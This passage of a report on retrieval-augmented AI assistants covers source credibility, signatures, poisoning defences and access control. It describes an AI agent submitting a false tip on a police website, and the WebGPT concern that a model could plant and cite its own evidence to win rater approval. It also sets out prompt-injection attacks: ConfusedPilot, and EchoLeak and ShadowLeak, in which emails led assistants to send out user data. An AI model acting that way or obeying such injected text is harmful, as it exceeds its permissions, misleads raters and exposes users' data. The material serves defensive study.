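Suppose a model gives *A*, the answer in the first table, a probability of 50% without sources. If the probability rises to 65% when the first table comes from a government registry and the second from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Details about an individual author, such as an academic title or age, made little difference.

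Showing a social media user's table twice overturned this ranking. All 13 models then favoured it over the government's, although no new source had appeared. When a single table named two users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's, so repeating the text had more effect than adding a second person behind it. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training on one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed about 79% of the repetition effect. All 13 models had to answer without reasoning first, so a current model that does reason first may do better.

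A publisher's name can also outweigh what a page contains. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different publishers. Some preferences were sensible. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health but 19% of the time on computer vision. Other preferences were hard to justify. For example, a model responded differently when given a publisher's age than when given its founding year. Asking models to set such preferences aside largely failed.

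An impostor could exploit these preferences, because a name in a prompt is only text. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when it gave its X account name. A model that fails to connect a real account with its owner may also fail to detect a fake one.

Models seem to judge a website's authority better from its address than from its text. In Yao, Zhang and Bi's *AuthorityBench* (2026), adding a page's text consistently made models worse at estimating a site's authority. The benchmark measures authority with PageRank, which is based on how many other sites link to a site and how prominent those are, so a model that does well may simply know which sites are famous. Still, filtering out low-authority documents made answers considerably more accurate on a test of 120 questions. Relevance can also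 compete with authority. In *SourceBench* (2026), which scores the web pages that AI answers cite, the search tool Gensee found highly relevant pages but scored lower on the authority of their authors and publishers.

There is less evidence on whether models use dates. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 32 of them, the retrieved pages disagreed and the answer didn't mention it. The researchers also checked whether answers took authority and recency into account when settling a conflict, but only for answers that had passed all the earlier checks. So few real answers got that far that the researchers had to construct examples to study the question.

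### Statistics that can't be right

Models can often detect bad evidence when someone asks them to look for it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a report that a company kept 75% of its customers. The report gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. The usual formula for the margin of error shows that this is impossible:

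1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

The interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points either side of 75%, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow. When asked to review the claim alone, all six models found this specific flaw at least 95% of the time.

The researchers then put claims of this kind into a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked for a single figure. They measured how far the model moved from the other sources' average, *c*, towards the suspect source's figure, *a*:

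influence = (model's estimate − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

A score of 0 means the model stayed with the other figures, and 1 means it adopted the suspect figure. Across three subjects, Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an interval looked suspicious but still decided to give the source significant weight.

Instructions helped some models more than Pradhan and Goley suggest when they describe the result as blanket scepticism. Models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but when the prompt told Opus 4.5 to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, its score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. GPT-5.4 made a similar distinction when given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. No real user would have that checklist, but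 a developer could add the simpler instruction to every prompt. That instruction still wouldn't catch a false claim with plausible numbers.

### Telling a model how reliable a source is

A developer could also put a reliability estimate next to each source. Probability theory gives a standard for how a model should respond. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. Its answer should multiply the odds on that option by:

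*r* / ((1 − *r*) / 3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

If a source is 90% reliable, the odds that its answer is correct should rise 27-fold. At 25%, the source is guessing, so the odds shouldn't change. At 0%, its answer is always wrong, so the model should rule it out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model moved substantially towards the source's answer at 25% and even at 0%. The models seem to have treated any mention of an answer as a reason to choose it.

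Other models do respond to the stated figure, but by very different amounts. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how much models followed a source that always gave a wrong answer:

| Model | Stated reliability 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

A low score in the last column isn't necessarily better. A model that treats the label as accurate has good reason to follow a source that is right 90% of the time, unless it is already confident of another answer. But the table does show that the same label would have a large effect in one product and almost none in another.

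Someone also has to supply an accurate estimate of how trustworthy each source is, and asking the model for one may not help much. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Removing doubtful documents before the model reads them, as Yao and colleagues did, may work better than attaching advice to them.

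### How a signed document works

A digital signature can establish that a document came from the publisher it names, which none of these methods can do. The fictional hospital's pharmacy, for example, could sign the formularies it issues so that its assistant accepts only those.

The pharmacy's software first computes a hash of the file, a number that serves as its fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Changing 3,000 mg to 5,000 mg in the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the original.

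The software then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the pharmacy holds. A matching public key, which anyone may have, can check a signature but can't create one. An older method called RSA shows how this works, here with numbers far too small to be secure. Let the hash be 4, the private key 7, and the public key the pair 3 and 33. The signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33:

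4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

To check the file, the assistant's software computes the hash again and applies the public key to the signature:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4

The two numbers match, so the file is the one the pharmacy signed. If somebody had altered it and its hash were now 5, the check would fail. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

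The software must also check that the public key belongs to the pharmacy, because a forger could make a new pair of keys and label it "Hospital Pharmacy". It therefore keeps a list of trusted signers, or of organisations trusted to vouch for signers by issuing certificates, but there is no mathematical way to determine who belongs on that list.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has turned this method into a standard for photographs, video and other files. Its content credentials are a signed record attached to a file. The record can state who made the file, when and with what tools, and it contains a hash that ties the record to the file. When someone edits a photograph in software that supports the standard, the software can add a new signed record that refers to the last. A viewer can then check the chain of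 edits against a list of trusted certificates.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain private key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't prove that the content is true. The hospital's 2019 formulary could have a valid signature and still give the wrong dose. A thief who copied the pharmacy's private key could also sign false formularies, and they would pass the check.

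Signatures are useful even when the signer is unreliable. If the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti signed its articles, software could recognise them on any site that copied them intact and tell readers where they came from. AI assistants in the Latvian election study rarely gave readers this information.

A missing signature proves very little, because most web pages have never had one and many platforms remove content credentials when users upload files. Secure web connections already confirm which domain a page came from, so a signature adds most when a document has left its original site. But a signature covers only the exact content that was signed, so if a website rewrites an article, the original signature doesn't cover the new version.

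### RAGShield's closed test

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applied signatures to a corpus of the kind a government agency might use to answer questions about taxes and benefits. In the April 2026 version, each document needs a valid signature to enter the collection. It also receives a trust score, from 1.0 for official legal texts down to 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. The retriever multiplies the trust score, *τ*, by the usual measure of how well the document matches the question:

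adjusted score = match × *τ*^α

The exponent α controls how much trust matters, and the main test set it to 1. The table applies the formula to a question about the maximum dose of melovadine, using invented match scores:

| Document | Match | Trust | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous page giving 5,000 mg | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2019 formulary, signed by the pharmacy | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
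| 2026 formulary, signed by the pharmacy | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Staff newsletter | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The anonymous page falls from first place to last, but the outdated formulary still ranks above the current one, because both come from the same trusted signer.

RAGShield also looks for contradictions, since a dishonest employee may have a valid signature. It flags a new document that is similar enough to an authoritative one to share its subject but not similar enough to be a copy. The rule doesn't compare the documents' claims, so an honest update to a dosing limit could trigger it too. Two other checks look for new documents that have little support in the collection or that differ from the typical document on their subject.

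Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. No attack succeeded, even when attackers had valid signatures, knew how the defence worked and planted documents to support one another. With only 200 questions, the true success rate of attacks in this setup could still be as high as about 2%.

The signature check stopped outsiders but not insiders, whose attacks succeeded on 8% to 11% of questions, the same as with no defence. The content checks alone stopped every attack in the test, so the zero success rate doesn't show that signatures were necessary. That result also isn't evidence about real signing systems, because Patil simulated the signatures with a simpler method that uses the same secret key for signing and checking. The attacks were also weak, succeeding on at most 13% of questions without any defence, compared with 97% for the *PoisonedRAG*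 attack in its original study.

RAGShield failed when an insider edited documents already in the collection, because it checked documents only when they arrived. Patil changed one number in each of 20 passages, such as 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Storing each file's hash and later checking the file against it would reveal such changes, as long as the insider couldn't also replace the stored hash.

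A revised version of the paper casts more doubt on the original result. It tested defences on 2,742 passages from US tax documents, using 430 attacks that changed figures or dates. A defence that only measured how closely passages resembled each other, as the first version's content checks did, let 82% of the attacks through, because changing one figure barely alters a passage's vector. The new RAGShield extracts the figures and compares them across sources, and blocked all 430. When attackers knew how it worked and wrote numbers in words or as percentages, it caught only 69% of the attacks.

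A test like this can show that the parts of a system work together and reveal some of its weaknesses, but not how the system would perform on millions of documents, with honest updates arriving every day and signers who disagree about the facts.

### Who would choose the signers for the open web?

At the hospital, the chief pharmacist could decide who may sign a formulary. A government agency can rank its own legal texts above public comments, as Patil's trust tiers do. But Patil notes that most government documents have no signing system, although the US Government Publishing Office signs the *Federal Register*, the official journal of US regulations.

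Nobody has comparable authority over the web. AI, search or browser companies could keep lists of trusted signers, and browser makers already decide which organisations may issue certificates for secure websites. But those certificates only confirm who controls a domain. A list that affected how pages rank would have to distinguish reliable publishers from unreliable ones, and publishers left off it could lose readers.

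A rule that favoured official sources would also favour official propaganda. In the Latvian study, Russia's foreign ministry was among the assistants' most common hostile sources, and it could easily obtain a valid signature. A dissident's account of a massacre may be more accurate than a ministry's denial, even if only the denial is signed. Schuster and colleagues, discussing the models' own preference for governments, argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because institutions can be captured and individuals sometimes know better.

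### Records that go out of date

A signature records a fact about a document's past, but the document can be discredited later. Journals retract papers when they discover serious errors or fraud, and chatbots have cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction.

Suppose a journal signs and publishes a trial in 2022 that finds melovadine safe for people with kidney disease. In 2025 the journal learns that the lead researcher invented half the patients, and it retracts the paper. The journal's page now displays a notice, but a university archive still has the original file, and dozens of reviews summarise its results. The archived copy passes the signature check because nobody has changed it. Adding a warning to it would make the check fail.

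An assistant therefore needs to check a document's current status as well as its signature. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, publishes a database of retractions that software can search. A hospital could keep a list of withdrawn formularies or give every formulary an expiry date. Such a list works only if someone updates it promptly and the software checks it each time it retrieves a document. It also wouldn't identify a review that relies on a retracted trial unless someone had recorded the link.

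### Five pages and one source

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources obtained their information separately. In this invented case, a health blogger misreads a trial and writes that melovadine is safe to take with alcohol. The blogger corrects the post a week later, but by then other sites have used it. When a nurse asks about alcohol, the hospital's assistant searches the web and retrieves five pages that agree:

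| Page | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|
| Regional news article | The blog post |
| Another newspaper with the same owner | The news article, word for word |
| AI-written encyclopedia entry | The news article |
| AI-written advice on a shopping site | The encyclopedia |
| Forum reply pasted from a chatbot | The encyclopedia |

Suppose the nurse starts with even odds that the claim is true, and that a page like these would contain the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One such page multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which gives a probability of 80%. Five independent pages would multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, for a probability of 99.9%. But the claim on all five pages comes from one person's mistake, so together they justify a probability of at most 80%.

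All five pages support the assistant's answer, so an audit of its citations would find nothing wrong. Signatures would confirm only that five different publishers issued the pages. If the assistant's answer then appears on another website, a later search may find six pages that support it.

Such duplication is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the genuine copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. In the Yuanbao audit, which covered only one Chinese search assistant, 33.2% of answers cited several pages that traced back to a single origin. All of those answers had passed a correctness check.

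To find out whether models notice shared origins, Metales and colleagues gave four of them news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. None of the models accepted more than 1% of the claims without a report. The table shows how many they accepted with different kinds of reports:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
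|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The note had little effect on the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, but too strong an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three copies from one source should count as about one report, but Gemini accepted 64% of the claims when they had one report and none when they had three labelled copies. It also rejected every true claim that had the same note. Gemini seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim, so a label like this could suppress accurate agency reports along with false ones.

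Software can instead remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied falsehoods that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of truths they accepted fell by at most about four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

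Rewriting defeats the simplest version of this defence. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and software that compared the wording did not link any of the rewrites to their originals. A second method checked whether the later article added names, dates or figures, as independent reporting usually does. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from a shared agency story or press release, because the journalists had added details of their own. Neither method can detect two publishers who agree on the same falsehood without copying each other.

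Developers can also train models to take into account whether sources are independent. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that scored answers partly on whether their sources had separate origins, then used the scores to train another model. The share of answers that passed the checks for independent sources and unacknowledged conflicts rose from 19% to 40%. The retrieved pages stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the model used them. When every page on a subject comes from one source, its answer can at best disclose that.

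## Who can read and change the documents a model retrieves from?

An organisation's AI assistant can often read more files than the person asking it a question. People outside the organisation can often add text to those files, for example by sending an email. Access control therefore has to limit both reading and writing, but a system can limit one well and neglect the other.

### How a shared index loses permissions

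A file system keeps a list of who may open each file. At the fictional hospital, six people in human resources may open the payroll spreadsheet. To make the spreadsheet searchable, software copies its passages into a shared index. The list of six people is not part of the text, so it isn't copied unless the developer attaches it to every passage. Without it, the retriever handles salaries like any other text, even when the person searching isn't one of the six.

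The software that builds the index needs to read nearly everything. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows*, a guide from a company that sells login and permission software, lists running searches with the same wide access as a common mistake. A retriever set up this way "returns whatever is semantically relevant, regardless of who asked". Okta also considers folder permissions too coarse a test, because permission to open a folder doesn't imply permission to read every document inside.

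Another mistake on the list is to rely on the model to withhold confidential information. A developer could put the salary in the prompt and tell the model to reveal it only to human resources. The only protection would then be the model following that instruction, and it has no dependable way to know who is asking or what that person may see. This advice is sound, although Okta profits from it.

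### A ward clerk asks about salaries

A ward clerk asks the assistant how much ward managers earn. These are the eight passages that match best, out of which the assistant normally reads five:

| Rank | Passage | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll entries for ward managers | Human resources |
| 2 | Draft plan to cut two ward manager posts | Directors |
| 3 | Letter offering a manager a rise | Human resources |
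| 4 | Published pay scale | All staff |
| 5 | Advertisement for a ward manager | All staff |
| 6 | Handbook page on pay grades | All staff |
| 7 | Union newsletter on pay talks | All staff |
| 8 | Notice of pay dates | All staff |

If the software filters after the search, it takes the top five passages and deletes the three that the clerk is not allowed to read. The model receives the pay scale and the advertisement, which are enough to answer the question. But if two more restricted passages had ranked above the pay scale, the clerk would have received no answer, even though the hospital publishes one.

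The developer can avoid this by fetching more passages and then filtering. If the clerk may read a share *f* of the matching passages, the retriever has to fetch about 5 / *f* to end up with five, which is 13 when *f* is 40% and 250 when it is 2%. The restricted text may also pass unnecessarily through search logs, or through a ranking model that another company runs, before the filter removes it.

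Filtering before the search limits it to passages the clerk may read, so the model receives those ranked fourth to eighth. Restricted text never leaves the index. However, every passage needs an up-to-date list of who may read it, so when somebody leaves human resources, the software has to update the list for every payroll passage. Searches can also become slower or less accurate, because fast vector search follows links between similar passages, and excluding most of the collection breaks many of those links.

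The hospital could instead build a separate index for each group. The clerk's question would then go only to the all-staff index, so a filter bug could not expose payroll entries because the search would never touch them. This works best when groups share almost nothing, as with two companies that use the same supplier's assistant. Inside one organisation, audiences overlap. A file for both directors and human resources has to go either into both groups' indexes, where someone has to update or delete each copy, or into a third index. Ten groups can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of readers, though no hospital would use them all.

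For most organisations, filtering before the search seems the best default, with separate indexes for customers or departments that must never mix.

### The confused deputy

When an assistant with access to payroll tells a clerk a manager's salary, the clerk has in effect used the assistant's permissions. Security researchers call the assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less access gets to act on their behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a program that could write to a company's billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to change that file told the program to save its output there, and the program overwrote the bills.

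Okta's remedy is to have the software present both the user's and the assistant's identities at every retrieval, and to allow access only to documents both may read. If a clerk using the assistant may open 400 files, the assistant may open 9,000, and 350 are on both lists, the search covers only those 350. The clerk's identity must stay attached to the request through every later step, including when one AI agent hands part of the job to another.

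Passing on the user's identity protects the hospital from a curious clerk. It gives much less protection against an outsider whose text reaches the assistant while it is working for a director. Because the director really is the one asking, the assistant has the director's permissions and every check passes. Okta accordingly says only that passing on the identity limits the damage from malicious instructions in retrieved text.

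### Weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Several well-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from an organisation's emails and files. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested it on an invented company where a saleswoman stores a fake sales report and shares it with colleagues. The fake report alone would not have deceived a reader, because Copilot described and linked to both the real report and the fake one, and the reader would have noticed the conflict.

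The researchers then added a sentence to the fake report stating that it took priority over all other documents, and Copilot left the real report out. When they added another instruction, Copilot stopped citing the fake report. A false confidentiality notice made Copilot refuse to answer any questions on the subject, which made the real report unavailable too. The saleswoman needed only permission to store a file and share it, not access to the executive's other documents.

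Copilot also used documents that no longer existed. It searched an index that it refreshed periodically, so a deleted file could still shape an answer, with a citation that led to a dead link. The researchers repeated the same question until the answer changed:

| What was deleted | Fake report | Genuine report |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

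These delays are short, and an attacker would need good timing to exploit them. A hospital that rebuilt its index once a night could have the same problem for up to 24 hours. Permissions can lag too. If somebody shares a confidential file with the wrong person and corrects the mistake a minute later, the index may already hold the text under the wrong permissions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues ran controlled tests, so no real company lost anything. They proposed defences but reported no fix by Microsoft.

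In 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal a user's data by sending them an email, without the user clicking on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email while helping the user, it followed instructions hidden in the text, collected other data that the user could read, and sent it to the attacker in a web request. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions and sent the data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot's security rules allowed.

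Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed it and knew of no attack on a customer. Similar flaws have appeared since. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which researchers sent an email that made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to them. The attack worked every time in their repeated tests. The request left from the AI service's side, so the victim's browser and employer might have recorded nothing. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which let attackers steal emails and authentication codes using specially written web links. Microsoft has patched that flaw too.

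Companies can label an email as confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a fault bypassed such rules without any attacker being involved. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft traced the fault to an error in its code, which let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the sent and draft folders. The company identified the problem on 21 January and began to release a fix in early February.

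Microsoft told the BBC that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to DIGIT. That is plausible, because users had written the affected emails themselves. But the companies had decided both who could read each email and whether the AI could use it, and Copilot enforced only the first decision. A user who doesn't realise that a summary draws on a confidential draft may well forward the summary.

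### What a refusal reveals

An answer can disclose that a document exists even if it contains none of the document's text. If the clerk asks about job cuts and the assistant replies, "I can't share the redundancy plan", the clerk learns that there is one. The name of a cited file may reveal as much, even if the clerk can't open it. Filtering out restricted documents after the search can reveal their existence more subtly. If the assistant normally lists five sources but lists only two for questions about ward managers, the clerk can guess that it removed three.

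Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attacks on retrieval systems and classed 16 of them as attempts to extract private knowledge or infer what a collection holds. Some of these attacks test whether a particular document is present, for instance by asking questions that the system could answer only if it had the document. In a medical collection, presence alone can be sensitive. For example, confirming that someone's record is in a hospital's index of patients in an HIV study discloses their diagnosis.

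The simplest defence is to give the same reply, such as "I found nothing you can read on this", whether a document is restricted or doesn't exist. But then an employee with a legitimate need for a restricted document won't know it exists, so they won't know to request access.

Permitted answers can also add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant state a team's average pay but not anyone's salary. The clerk asks about a team of five and learns that the average is £40,000. The clerk then asks about the four members other than the manager, whose average is £35,000. The manager's salary follows:

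(5 × £40,000) − (4 × £35,000) = £60,000

Both answers obeyed the rule, so checking each question separately can't prevent the disclosure, which comes from combining them. Some of the defences that Xu and colleagues list use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise. If each average could be wrong by up to £1,000 in either direction, the clerk's result could be wrong by up to £9,000 (5 × £1,000 + 4 × £1,000). But the noise also makes answers to legitimate questions less accurate, and the system has to stop the clerk from repeating the questions and averaging out the noise.

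### Who can add text

The permissions discussed so far decide who can read a document. They place no limit on who wrote the words in it, as some typical hospital documents show:

| Document | Who supplies the text | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulary | Four pharmacists | All staff |
| Complaint ticket | Any patient, through a web form | The complaints team |
| Product leaflet | A supplier | Purchasing and ward staff |
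| Drug recall notice | An automatic feed from a regulator | All staff |
| Incoming email | Anyone who has the address | The recipient |
| Meeting summary | An AI tool | The people invited |

Hundreds of people can read the formulary, but only four can write to it. A complaint ticket has only a handful of readers, but any patient in the city can write one. An administrator who looked only at read permissions would correctly rank the ticket as better protected for confidentiality, but would miss that it is among the documents least protected against false content.

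Restricting who can read documents may not protect them if too many people can add or change them. EchoLeak exposed confidential data, but the attacker began by adding a document in the form of an email, which anyone who can email an employee can do. A filter that checks read permissions would have let the email through because the victim was allowed to read it.

The hospital could restrict certain questions to documents that only trusted people can change. For a question about doses, the assistant would search only the pharmacy's folder. That would keep out patients' tickets and suppliers' leaflets, even one of which can have a large effect on answers. It would also keep out a drug recall notice until a pharmacist copied it into the folder, so the hospital would need somebody to do this promptly. The hospital would also need to check the folder's settings, because file-sharing software may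 let everyone who can open a document edit it.

### Models that write what they later retrieve

Models can also change the documents they retrieve from. Jacob Hilton raised the possibility that a model might edit a Wikipedia page and then cite it, and the WebGPT paper discusses it too. Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model with access to web forms could create a reliable-looking reference this way. They also noted that if the model stumbled on the trick during reinforcement learning, without being taught it, training would probably reinforce it.

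Raters judge only whether the quoted text supports the answer. If the model adds a sentence to a page to match its answer and then quotes it, that sentence will support the answer better than almost anything the model could find, so the answer earns a high score. A rater could catch this by opening the page's edit history, but OpenAI designed its method to spare raters that kind of research.

Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low because it could not fill in forms. They argued that as models become more capable, the burden of proving web access safe should grow, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave under observation so that developers can catch misbehavior early.

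Current agents can fill in forms, and at least one has added false information to an outside record. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of the tip nearly twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and said the site had never forwarded it to them.

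WebGPT's safety rested on its inability to write to the web. An agent with a browser can write to it, and Haiku did so where it should not have when it submitted the tip. This was not self-citation, because the model wasn't trying to support an answer and nothing suggests that it or any other model later retrieved the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases Anthropic has found had minimal impact.

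A model's answer can become a source for later answers without anyone in the organisation intending it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how an employee asks Copilot a question, gets an answer based on a fake report, and saves the answer in a new document. Copilot can then retrieve that document for someone else. By then the attacker may have deleted the fake report, leaving only the document that the employee wrote in good faith.

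The same sequence could undo the easy correction in the melovadine case. The assistant tells a nurse that the maximum dose is 4,000 mg, based on the 2019 formulary, and the nurse pastes the answer into the ward's handover notes. The pharmacy discovers the old formulary and deletes it. The next nurse who asks may still get 4,000 mg as the answer, with a citation to the handover notes. The pharmacy would have to find every document that repeated the figure, and the first nurse probably didn't record that it came from the assistant.

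Agents that keep a memory between sessions, such as notes on past tasks, have a more direct version of this problem. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory and so affect what it later retrieves, plans or does. These attacks show that a bad record can outlast the conversation that produced it. Because they involve an attacker, they don't measure how often an agent's own mistakes, once saved to memory, cause errors later.

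A developer could reduce the risk by labelling every passage that a model wrote and not letting the assistant cite those passages as evidence. The assistant could still use its notes to find the original document, then cite that. Labelling is fairly simple for a memory that only the agent writes to, because the software can track where each record came from. It is much harder for shared files. If a nurse types the assistant's figure into the handover notes, the software will label that passage as the nurse's own.

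## Does retrieval make a model's behaviour easier to control?

Operators can control many of the facts a model reports by editing the documents it retrieves. This works best when the model has no firm answer of its own. Editing documents controls a model's behaviour much less reliably. Many models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can retrieve documents, and a retrieved page can contain instructions that the operator never approved.

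### Adding and deleting facts

Retrieval changes a model's answers most easily when the facts are new. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 238 questions drawn from news stories of March 2024. The model answered 9% correctly from memory and 97% when it had the relevant article, with no retraining.

Removing a document's influence is harder, because the model may have learned the same text in training. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training a small model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put copyrighted books and news in a separate datastore that the model consulted only when it ran. If a publisher objected, the operator could delete its text from the datastore, and that copy could no longer affect any prediction.

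The researchers tested this on the seven Harry Potter books. They measured how well the model predicted each book when the datastore held the other six, and again when it held none. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

| System | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO without a datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO with the other six books in the datastore | 12.9 |
| SILO with all the Harry Potter books removed | 16.5 |
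| Pythia, trained on a collection that includes the books | 10.1 |

Removing the books eliminated 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest came from other books. Pythia, in the last row, had learned from the novels in training, so it predicted them best of all, even without a datastore. Deleting the novels from a search index would leave that knowledge in place. Most commercial models are closer to Pythia than to SILO in this respect, because their developers train them on large amounts of web text.

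In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to individual facts. They used software to extract 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored them in a database. Training taught the model to request a fact at the right point in a sentence but not to predict the fact itself, so it did little to make the model memorize the fact. Correcting a fact then means changing one database entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version of the approach, reports that deleting entries made a model forget chosen facts without harming its other abilities, while a method that retrained the weights harmed them somewhat.

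Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether facts deleted from a limited memory language model were gone. They made 12,228 deletions, including entries that gave the same fact under other names, then asked for each fact with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so its weights had kept almost none of the deleted facts.

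With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time with the original database and 13.6% of the time with one that the researchers had filled with closely related entries. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for its seat of government could still supply "Washington, D.C." The model had answered only about a third of these questions correctly before the deletions, so at 13.6% it was still right about two-fifths as often as before.

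A rights holder who wants an article removed faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the operator would have to find the copies and summaries too.

### When the model already has an answer

Correcting a fact is different from adding one because the model may keep giving its old answer. ClashEval tested this with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses and sports records. Wu and colleagues gave each model a document with the right answer, then versions altered to make the answer slightly or wildly wrong.

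One test question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to the document's figure when that was the correct 30 mg, and also when it was a false 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Across the whole test, models were less likely to follow a document the further its answer was from their own, which gives some protection against absurd errors but little against plausible ones.

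The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer when only one of the two sources was right:

| Model | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

These models are all obsolete now, but the pattern is still useful. The models usually accepted corrections, but they also accepted many errors. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were equally easy to correct, yet GPT-4o was about twice as easy to mislead, so a model can become harder to mislead without becoming harder to correct.

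A model's confidence also mattered. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability the model gave its own answer before seeing the document. In the subject where confidence mattered most, the relation was roughly:

change in rate of following the document = −0.45 × change in confidence

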